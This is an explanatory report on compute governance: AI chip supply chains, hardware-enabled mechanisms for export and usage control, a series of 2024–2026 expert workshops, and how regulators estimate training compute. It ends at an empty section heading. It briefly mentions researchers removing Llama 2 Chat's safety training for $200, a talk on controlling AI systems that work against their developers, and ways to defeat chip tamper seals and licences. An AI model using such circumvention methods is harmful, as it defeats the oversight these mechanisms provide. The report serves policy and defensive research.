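# Compute governance: what workshops of hardware, chip-design and policy experts have tried to establish

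## What is compute governance, and why does it start with chips?

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it needs. "Compute" means processing power, which for advanced AI comes from a small class of specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. An executive order that President Joe Biden signed a year later required AI developers to tell the government about any training run above a set amount of computation, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Other ideas are mostly still proposals, such as chips that would confirm their own location or stop working when a licence runs out. Since 2024, chip designers, hardware-security specialists and policy researchers have met in a series of workshops to ask which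 of these ideas would work.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for starting with hardware. The nineteen researchers who wrote it came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere.

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens and which are also good at doing many simple calculations at once. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database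 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. An H100 can do up to about 990 trillion FLOP per second.

That is nowhere near enough to train a large model alone. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Sastry and colleagues assume that a chip delivers 30% of its peak speed in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 2,000 years to train GPT-4, and 20,000 of them would need about 39 days. At 2023 rental prices, the training would cost roughly $100 million.

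So developers build clusters, in which many AI chips work as one machine. The links between the chips, called the interconnect, matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. In training, each chip handles a share of the model or the data, and the chips have to combine their results repeatedly before they can continue. If the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Such a cluster is also hard to overlook, because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

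To train a model, the cluster processes an enormous amount of text or other data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions improve. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request, without changing its weights. One copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but so many people send requests that inference takes up most AI compute. Amazon's cloud division once said it accounted for 90% of its machine-learning work.

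The difference between training a model and running it matters a good deal to regulators. Training a leading model takes a large industrial site, but the resulting weights are a file that a thief can copy and run on modest hardware almost anywhere.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues describe three technical ingredients of AI: data, algorithms and compute, all of which require human talent. Compute stands out because developers have bought so much of it. From 2010, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so much of the growth came from spending more on bigger clusters. This spending produced better models, because models have tended to improve in a fairly regular way as compute, data and model size increase together.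 Researchers call these regularities scaling laws.

To be a good target for regulation, compute must be practical to control as well as important. Talent is important too, but governments can't easily count it or control its movement. The paper claims that compute has four properties that make control practical.

Compute is detectable because big clusters need big buildings, power contracts and permits. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse a customer. While one person uses it, nobody else can use the same capacity. By contrast, once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost and the original owner cannot take them back. The paper's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, since people can count chips and look up their speed, memory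 and bandwidth. Finally, a few firms dominate the supply chain.

The paper rates each ingredient, and the trained model that results, on all four:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
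| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and some are debatable. Leading companies now keep their best algorithms secret, so "low" seems too low a rating for the excludability of frontier algorithms. The "high" ratings for compute also need qualifying. Satellite images can show a data centre, but most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and the images don't show which models run inside. A determined state could also put a cluster underground, though this would be expensive.

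Counting chips is also difficult in practice. Epoch AI converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds, so one of Google's seventh-generation chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Its figures come from earnings calls, analysts and the press, and most of its 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two because companies do not consistently publish the numbers. An official registry with compulsory reporting ought to do better.

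Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use AI, as they do with most products, but think this would miss the worst cases. Regulators cannot find every copy of a model once its weights have leaked, and some harms, such as a design for a pathogen, spread far beyond the place where someone used the model. Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, compared governing AI models after deployment to "chasing shadows" in *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge press release about the paper. The argument for governing compute is strongest for dangers that appear during training or soon after it, and much weaker for harmful uses of a model that is already on thousands of hard drives.

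### Who makes the chips

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and different companies lead each one. Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, it had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of all the AI computing power shipped between April and June 2026, with Google second at 25.4%, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). This estimate includes Google's own chips, which are not GPUs and so are not counted in the first figure. A regulator who dealt only with Nvidia in that quarter would have missed more than a third of the new supply.

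Fabrication, the manufacturing itself, is more concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other firms' designs, including Nvidia's and Google's. It took 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Counterpoint Research, which counts slightly differently, has TSMC's share rising from 69% at the end of 2024 to 73% in early 2026. Lahiri's *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* reports Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter of 2026 as 75%. These shares cover all kinds of chips, including cheap parts for household electronics. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips alone was higher, at about 90% in 2020.

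TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think older machines could also produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently, so ASML's monopoly mainly slows rivals down.

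Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated as well. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors would therefore have few companies to visit, but most of the chips they found there would not be used to train the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then.

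Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, another physical input that is hard to produce and that inspectors can track. The chip industry is more concentrated, which seems to make it easier to govern. The dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. But smuggled GPUs are harder to detect at a border because, unlike uranium, they don't emit radiation that a detector can pick up.

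### Visibility, allocation, enforcement

The paper sorts possible policies by what they would let a government do. Monitoring policies would provide visibility, meaning knowledge of who is building advanced AI. Cloud companies could report very large training jobs, for instance, since they already bill customers by the hour for each chip. A registry could record every sale and resale of an AI chip.

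Allocation means influencing who gets compute. Export controls, the best-known example, deny chips to certain buyers. Governments can also direct compute to people they want to help, as the US National AI Research Resource does for academics. A more radical version is a "compute reserve", an authority that would buy most leading chips and release them at a chosen pace, somewhat as a central bank manages the money supply.

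Enforcement means stopping or punishing people who break the rules. Fines and courts can do some of this, but the paper's newer suggestion is to build the rule into the chip. Such a feature is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM), which is anything in an AI chip or related hardware, including its built-in software, that helps to verify or enforce a policy on the chip's use. A HEM might limit how many chips can work together, or prevent a huge training run from starting until several parties have approved it, much as electronic locks on nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person. The categories overlap, since a HEM that only reports a chip's location gives visibility, and export controls partly serve to enforce other rules.

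Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this work is at an early stage. They describe enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and disagree among themselves about which of their own proposals would be desirable. They call cutting off access to compute "a blunt instrument", because a chip ban affects a country's cancer researchers as well as its weapons designers. Monitoring can expose private or commercial information, and a body with the power to switch off the world's AI chips would attract people who wanted to abuse that power. They would therefore reserve controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards.

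Some dangerous systems would still use too little compute to be covered. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Researchers used $200 and one GPU to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Algorithms also become more efficient each year, so any given ability takes less compute. The authors accept these gaps to keep the policy narrow. They want to leave consumer hardware unregulated, and they estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all the chips produced in 2022.

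### The security vocabulary

Almost every hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) relies on a few ideas from computer security, and an ordinary iPhone uses all of them. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the iPhone as an example of hardware that already enforces rules, since its chip helps keep unauthorised apps off the phone.

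A digital signature relies on a key pair, two long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Changing a single letter of the message makes the check fail, and forging a signature without the private key is infeasible.

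Firmware is the low-level software that gets a device's hardware running before anything else loads. When an iPhone starts, a small program that Apple fixed permanently into the chip checks Apple's signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system, in a process called secure boot. The first program must be one that nobody can rewrite, and the phone also needs its own secret key that never leaves the chip. The protected part of the chip that holds both is called the root of trust.

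A bank can use remote attestation to check that it is dealing with a genuine phone and an unaltered copy of its app. The bank's server sends the phone a random number. The phone signs that number, together with a statement about the device and the app, using a key held in its protected hardware, and the server checks the signature. The random number prevents a fraudster from replaying an old answer. A regulator could use the same procedure to check remotely which firmware an AI chip is running.

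The last term is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change the code and data inside it. An iPhone processes face scans in a similar isolated area, which the phone's main operating system cannot read. In a data centre, a TEE combined with attestation could let an AI developer prove how much compute a training run used without handing over its data or code.

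AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of these features, which CNAS counts in favour of HEMs. It also warns that companies do not usually design the commercial versions to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Unlike most phone owners, the owner of a smuggled AI chip wants its checks to fail, and can take the chip to a laboratory to try to defeat them.

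## Which expert workshops have been held, and what did they conclude?

No single profession knows enough to design a rule that an AI chip can enforce. Policy researchers know what a regulator has to check and why. Chip designers know what chips can do and how many years a change takes to reach customers. Engineers who run large training clusters know how the machines are wired, how often chips fail and how technicians handle the failures.

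### What each group knows

The fixed set, an idea for stopping a buyer from assembling a huge cluster, shows why the mix of experts matters. The manufacturer seals a group of chips into a pod. Chips inside the pod exchange data at full speed but communicate only slowly with anything outside it, so joining many pods to train a leading model is impractical. The design assumes that the set never changes, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips and network equipment fail often enough that operators need to swap them.

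If two chips in a hundred fail each year, a pod of 256 loses about five annually. If failed chips can't be replaced, the pod keeps shrinking. If they can, someone could use the repair procedure to add unapproved chips. So some authority would have to approve each replacement, securely and probably remotely, and the paper lists how to do that as an open question. Requiring approval makes the fixed set much less simple and more like the main alternative, the adjustable cap, which lets an authority change how many chips may work together.

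Cluster engineers have raised other practical problems. One proposal is to put each chip in a sealed case that disables it if somebody breaks in. If each case raised a false alarm once in ten years, an operator with 20,000 chips would face five or six false alarms a day, any of which might interrupt training. The case also has to let out the heat from a chip that draws hundreds of watts. Some developers want to keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, which is a problem for any scheme that requires a chip to prove its location by answering a distant server.

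Engineers also need policy experts to determine which adversaries a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) must resist and how well it must work. Export rules apply to countries, so a location check doesn't need to identify the building a chip is in. In its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy considered an error of roughly 100 to 500 kilometres good enough for policy, and wanted the chip's precise position to stay private. An engineer unfamiliar with export controls might have spent years on unnecessary accuracy.

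Longview describes hardware security, cryptography, AI safety, machine learning and government as fields that "don't typically interact". Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher who also worked on the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, made a similar remark when he opened the second day of a Washington conference in 2025. Heim, in *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, called it "such a rare occasion to actually have hardware engineers in D.C." The main meetings since 2024 were these:

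| Date | Meeting | Who took part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | RAND workshop on HEMs, online | 13 experts from AI and chip firms, civil society and government |
| August 2024 | Workshop on HEMs for responsible AI development | Researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy |
| 31 May to 1 June 2025 | Technical Innovations for AI Policy, Washington | More than 150 technical experts, researchers and policymakers |
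| 19 July 2025 | Technical AI governance workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference | Researchers presenting papers |
| 26 January 2026 | US standards institute's workshop on hardware security | Industry, academia and government |
| 30 to 31 March 2026 | Second Technical Innovations for AI Policy, Washington | More than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists |
| 17 May 2026 | Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AVID), beside a major computer-security conference | More than 100 researchers and engineers |
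| 3 June 2026 | Verifying the Stack, Washington | About 100 people from policy, technology, national security, investment, human rights and law |
| July 2026 | Second technical AI governance workshop at ICML, Seoul | Researchers presenting papers |

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, grew out of a 2019 workshop and examined how AI developers could make claims that outsiders could verify. Among other things, it recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips. The two workshops held in 2024 discussed what those features should do.

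### RAND's thirteen experts

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, held its workshop after a round of interviews. The thirteen participants compared four possible hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) in three activities. Kulp, Siu and Heim published the results fourteen months later in *Insights from a Workshop on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2025).

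One finding was that no single mechanism would be enough. Each one covers little. A regulator would learn nothing about the model a chip is training from proof that the chip is in Malaysia, and a limit on cluster size wouldn't help the regulator detect that somebody had moved the whole cluster to another country.

Another finding was that simpler and narrower mechanisms looked more feasible. A mechanism with one job has fewer parts for an attacker to probe and an engineer to test. But combining the two findings means using several small mechanisms, each of which somebody has to build, secure and maintain, so the whole system may not be so simple.

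Another suggestion from the workshop was that governments could get companies to adopt HEMs by making them a condition of chip sales. An exporter would get permission to sell an advanced chip abroad if the chip carried an agreed mechanism. Kulp and other RAND researchers had already worked on this idea earlier in 2024, in a study of technical features that might exempt chips from US export controls. O'Gara and colleagues credit that study with introducing the fixed set.

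A condition of sale gives a chip company a commercial reason to cooperate, unlike a general appeal to safety. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that if regulators could reliably see where chips end up, they would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries, and companies could keep selling there. O'Gara and colleagues are less hopeful about relaxing existing controls, because they think governments would first need extremely high confidence in a mechanism and would probably want other safeguards as well.

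### The August 2024 workshop

The second workshop had a wider purpose. O'Gara and colleagues wrote it up in a paper that starts from four requirements for large-scale AI computing: governments should be able to control access to it, outsiders should be able to verify how developers use it, it should withstand sophisticated attacks, and oversight should not destroy privacy or expose trade secrets. The last requirement often conflicts with the first two.

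The paper covers four mechanisms, which it doesn't present as the only options. Chips could sign records of the computation they perform, which would let a developer prove how much compute a training run used. They could confirm which other chips they are connected to, or refuse connections beyond a limit. They could prove roughly where they are. Under offline licensing, they could slow down or stop once a licence ran out. For each, the paper describes how the mechanism might work, how an opponent might attack it and what researchers still need to find out.

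The paper leaves too much open to serve as a blueprint. It has 24 bullet points of open questions about the four mechanisms, and eight of them concern location verification, which people sometimes present as the easy case. Some of the questions are very basic, such as which quantity a licensed chip should count.

All the mechanisms face four kinds of difficulty, the first of which is physical tampering. Much of the research on sealed and self-protecting hardware concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, and nobody has extensively tested those methods on chips as hot and complex as an H100. The authors warn that such tests may be difficult without cooperation from AI chip designers. They suggest starting instead with field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture. That is a sensible start, but a protection that works on one of these might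 not work on an AI chip.

Privacy is the difficulty with the most discouraging history. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, a component for telecommunications equipment with built-in government access to voice messages. People objected to the surveillance, critics pointed to technical weaknesses that could cause leaks, and the chip was never widely used. O'Gara and colleagues take this as a warning and suggest several safeguards. A mechanism should disclose only specified facts, with the owner's knowledge. Its design could be public, so that developers can see what it reports. Updates could require approval from several countries, and chips would reject any update without it.

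They also warn that a monitoring system meant to calm a race could make it worse. If the system leaked, or developers merely feared that it would, companies might speed up their work to stay ahead of rivals who could learn their secrets.

The third difficulty is practical. Mechanisms add cost, can interrupt training and take time to build. Meanwhile, manufacturers keep producing chips without them, and those chips are harder to govern. The paper therefore suggests that ideas requiring major changes to chip design, which could take several years to reach production, look less promising, and that methods that work on existing chips are especially valuable.

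The last is that chips and training methods change. A mechanism designed around Nvidia's products might not suit the chips other companies now design. If developers learn to train strong models across many distant sites with slow links between them, limits on cluster size will become much less effective, while licences and location checks are less likely to be affected.

Given this uncertainty, the paper calls for researchers to develop a set of tools that governments and AI developers "can choose to use (or not use) in the future", and leaves open which rules governments should adopt. It argues that this research has to be done before anyone knows whether it will be needed, because governments facing a crisis without suitable hardware would have to wait years for it.

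This is a good argument for research but a weaker one for putting the mechanisms into chips. Once they are in millions of chips, they make control easier for every later government, including a bad one, and give attackers a new target. The authors acknowledge both risks and, like Sastry and colleagues, suggest limiting controls to the largest systems and the gravest dangers. But a later government could drop those limits, and the hardware would still be there.

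### From chips to evidence

The meetings of 2025 and 2026 were larger and covered far more than chips. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran the 2025 Washington conference with the Foundation for American Innovation, CNAS and RAND. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025) records that Congressman Bill Foster asked there for location verification on the most advanced AI chips, and for licences that owners would have to renew periodically to keep their chips running. Both were among the four mechanisms from the August workshop, held less than a year earlier.

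In the same recap, FAR.AI's staff concluded that "viable technical solutions are within reach" and that chip tracking was moving from concept to practice. This is an organiser's account of its own conference, and it is much more optimistic than the August paper with its 24 sets of questions. A year later, FAR.AI's account of the second conference, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), opened under the heading "Governing AI Requires Tools We Don't Yet Have". The second conference also covered a wider range of subjects. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026* (2026) lists child safety and the division of power between federal and state governments among them.

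Researchers could test their arguments on each other at the two ICML workshops. The programme for ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) lists only a ten-minute talk on the August 2024 paper, so most of the scrutiny must have happened elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had six papers at the 2026 workshop. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one is about how governments might lose the option of governing AI by delaying. Another examines how far distributed training threatens compute governance and suggests countermeasures. O'Gara and colleagues had raised both worries, and MIRI's researchers were still working on them two years after the August workshop.

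The AVID workshop in May 2026 came closest to continuing the technical work of 2024. FAR.AI hosted it with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Participants discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without full access to the model or the data centre. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that the clear favourite for a first application was proving which version of a model is running. This would let an auditor confirm that a company is still using the model the auditor tested. It would also help the company detect tampering by insiders, so developers have their own reason to build the tool. Participants thought existing methods could probably provide this proof.

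That is less ambitious than limiting what a chip can do. It fits the RAND group's preference for narrow mechanisms, and it needs no regulator to make companies adopt it. But it doesn't show how a developer trained the model or how much compute the training used. The AVID participants named evidence about training as a direction for future research, although the August 2024 group had put compute accounting first on its list.

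Speakers at AVID compared several ways of getting evidence. A chip can attest, from inside a trusted execution environment, to the software it is running. Cryptographers can produce a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular answer. An auditor can rerun a sample of the work and compare the results, or use sensors in the data centre to measure its power use. Each method has a different weakness. Attestation, for instance, depends on trusting the company that made the chip. According to the organisers' summary, the hardest case is a data centre controlled by a state, where attestations from inside the machines would probably not be enough without outside measurement.

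The August 2024 group preferred methods that could be added to existing chips over ones that needed new designs. Two years later, participants at AVID asked how to build verification systems without adding or replacing any hardware in the data centre, which would save money and time and reduce the owner's security worries. Most methods for doing this are not yet ready for use at scale, though the participants thought that recent progress in cryptography and secure computing had made them increasingly realistic.

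Two other meetings in 2026 drew people from outside the AI safety world. For one, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited industry, academia and government to discuss general hardware security. Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026), in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, report a call for shared vocabularies and evidence-based models of trust. They also suggest that government purchasing rules and pilot programmes could give companies an incentive to build secure hardware. Shared vocabulary matters because a regulator can't make tamper resistance a condition of sale until buyers, sellers and courts agree on what it means. O'Gara and colleagues had to write their own definitions of "tamper-resistant" and "tamper-evident", and said that some research would need stricter ones.

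The other was Verifying the Stack, organised by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, a law firm and the Institute for Security and Technology. Alvarez & Marsal's white paper, *Verifying the Stack: How to Promote Global Adoption of US AI While Preventing Adversary Exploitation* (2026), presents a commercial version of the RAND group's idea, in which verification helps American companies sell more hardware abroad. Consultancies and law firms could earn money from a compliance regime, so their interest is not impartial evidence that one would work. It does suggest that some businesses now expect customers for compliance services.

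### Money for prototypes

Engineers need funding to answer the questions that workshops identify. The largest call for proposals to come out of this work was Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025. Longview expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. That is a large sum for a small research field, but at most about a tenth of what GPT-4's training would have cost at 2023 rental prices.

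Longview asked for designs and prototypes that companies could use within one to five years, preferably on current Nvidia hardware. It also asked for sealed cases that fit over existing chips, and for teams of specialists to try to break the mechanisms, which would address the gap in testing that O'Gara and colleagues found. Longview was willing to pay for attacks on features already in Nvidia's H100, such as the protected memory that would hold a secret key. A flaw in these features could be impossible to repair after manufacture, and several proposed mechanisms depend on the same few parts.

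Longview's call also uses a classification from the 2024 CNAS report to set out which opponents a HEM can handle. Ordinary companies mostly aren't looking for ways to break the rules, so Longview thinks regulators can check them without special hardware. A hostile state that doesn't care about being caught will probably defeat any mechanism. In between are opponents who would cheat only if nobody noticed. Against them, a mechanism doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as it makes cheating expensive or likely to leave traces, and inspections, cameras and diplomatic penalties can help.

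This reasoning suits agreements between governments that want to comply, or at least appear to, better than it suits smuggling. Someone who has already smuggled chips into a forbidden country has less to fear from a broken seal because no inspector will check it. For smuggled chips, a mechanism has to make the chip less useful or send an alert when the chip stops responding.

The most ambitious item was a new organisation to build flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A FlexHEG would put a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, where it could check the chip's work against rules that can change over time. Longview offered a first grant of $2 million to $10 million and hoped for working devices within two to three years, but warned that the design would take many person-years to build and secure. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency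 (ARIA) had already commissioned a series of studies on the idea, which produced reports but no device whose security could be tested. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that the most distinctive advantages of FlexHEGs are in international governance.

By mid-2026, people who wanted to build prototypes or start organisations could get more support. After AVID, the organisers offered quick research grants, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, was running an incubator for new organisations. RAND and two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, were hiring engineers to develop prototype verification systems. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal on AI verification and evaluation, plus help finding funding and a team.

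### How much weight the conclusions can bear

The RAND workshop had only thirteen participants. If nine of them called a mechanism feasible, the usual 95% interval for support among all qualified experts would run from about 39% to 91%, even if RAND had chosen the thirteen at random. It did not, and no workshop of this kind does. People who think that governing chips is a bad idea or a waste of time have less reason to give up a day to discuss how to do it.

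The workshops are still useful for finding faults. One engineer who has replaced dead chips can show that the simple version of the fixed set has a problem, however many people in the room agree. A group of thirteen, or even two or three, can find such problems. But discussion can't show that a mechanism would survive a determined attacker, because nobody present may have thought of the flaw that matters. The lists of attacks and open questions are therefore the most reliable part of the 2024 results, while the judgements of feasibility are informed guesses.

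The same few people also took part in several of these efforts. Kulp helped to write up both workshops of 2024, and in 2026 he led a discussion at AVID about measuring chips' power use. Heim was an author of the RAND report and spoke at the Washington conference. James Petrie, an author of the August paper, had proposed a detailed design for offline licensing and also works on FlexHEGs. The Center for AI Safety, where another author of that paper worked, co-hosted AVID. Two more of the paper's authors were among the organisers of a seminar in Japan on AI and hardware security, planned for September 2026. The seminar's description, NII Shonan Meeting's *Cutting-edge AI and Hardware Security* (2026), includes a sentence about HEMs that is almost word for word from the paper's abstract.

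This is normal in a young field, and probably unavoidable, but it means that agreement between meetings isn't independent confirmation. In the August paper, some authors were also assessing ideas they had helped to invent. Kulp had worked on the fixed set, and he and Petrie had both worked on licensing. To their credit, the paper's licensing section includes several ways to cheat the scheme, some of them from Petrie's earlier work.

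The most serious absence is the companies that make the chips, although RAND did include people from chip firms. The August paper has ten authors, from universities, RAND, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. None is from a chip vendor or a company that runs large clusters. The published speaker list for FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025) includes only one person from a company that designs its own leading AI chips, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, who spoke about controlling AI systems that might work against their developers. Chip engineers may have been in the audience, since the organisers kept the names of ordinary attendees private, but nobody from Nvidia gave a talk on how a location check would affect a product schedule.

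Chip companies do discuss security in other settings. Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, contributed to the National Academies' *Enabling a Resilient U.S. Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2024), the proceedings of a workshop held the same month as RAND's. One subject was the difficulty of engaging with companies early in the design cycle, when a new security feature would have to be added. Cluster operators are even harder to find among workshop participants. An expert from an AI company may never have replaced a chip, and the RAND group's broad categories don't show whether any participant had run a cluster.

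The August paper also has no authors at Chinese institutions, though it includes researchers based in Britain, the Netherlands and Singapore. No speaker named in the accounts of the 2025 Washington conference or AVID represented a Chinese institution either. This hardly matters for export controls, which don't need the target's consent, but it matters a great deal for an agreement between rival governments. The Chinese government might see a mechanism that satisfies thirteen experts in an American workshop as an American device for spying on Chinese data centres.

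The groups usually agree only on modest points. RAND's participants thought no single mechanism would suffice, O'Gara and colleagues recommended several layers of defence, and the AVID participants wanted to combine evidence from hardware, cryptography and outside measurement. None of the groups thought the work was close to finished.

They differ more on how general a mechanism should be. The RAND group thought narrow mechanisms were more feasible. O'Gara and colleagues also like simple components, and suspect that a basic counter and a secure key might sometimes replace a full trusted execution environment. But they also want mechanisms flexible enough to support rules that nobody has written yet, and FlexHEG goes furthest in that direction. A narrow mechanism is easier to build, inspect and trust, but a change in training methods may make it useless within a few years. A flexible one could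 adapt to the change, but it contains more code to attack, and a suspicious owner has to accept that somebody can alter the rules after the sale. In its call, Longview offers to fund both kinds and says that narrow designs "might be technically easier and more desirable".

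## Can a regulator tell how much computing an AI developer is using?

The amount of computing is the most immediately useful thing that participants in the 2024 workshops wanted chips to report, because governments have already based laws on it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but developers plan large training runs well ahead and can calculate the amount before there is a model to test.

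### The thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer then takes on extra safety duties, but can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk itself. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to cross it, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025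 into compliance, according to EUbusiness.

President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. After Trump revoked the order, three states adopted the same number, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York passed its own in December 2025 and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, amended it three months later to match California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require independent safety audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. Only California's law is in force so far, because the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

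Fixed compute thresholds become outdated. If the compute behind notable models kept doubling every six months, it would grow 64-fold in three years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Critics of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, worried that it might catch routine work while missing smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's legislators nevertheless removed the attorney general's power to adjust SB 53's definitions. According to a California Assembly analysis, a state agency will instead send the legislature recommendations each year.

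Regulators mostly get this figure from the developer. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to disclose their practices while giving government bodies the power to check. To check a compute figure, a regulator must be able to reconstruct it.

### Two ways to count

One method estimates computing use from the hardware. If a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice, the chips together do 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than three days and reach 10^26 in about 29 days. Newer chips take less time. Epoch AI counts Google's seventh-generation chip as about 2.3 H100s, so 100,000 of those would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 30 hours and 10^26 in less than 13 days.

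The 40% rate is the weak point in this estimate. Sastry and colleagues assumed 30%, which would stretch the H100 run to 39 days. A 33-day run would therefore exceed a 10^26 limit at 40% but not at 30%, and a regulator who knew only the number of chips and the dates couldn't tell which had happened.

The other method estimates training compute from the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into working out how to correct the weights. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, very close to the 5.76 × 10^23 usually given for it. Many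 newer models use only some of their weights on each token, so only those weights are counted.

An auditor with both figures can compare them. If the hardware could have done three times as much work as the finished model seems to need, the chips may have sat idle, or the developer may have abandoned several runs or trained another model. But both methods need facts that the developer holds, so someone else must be able to confirm at least some of them.

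### What cloud companies can see

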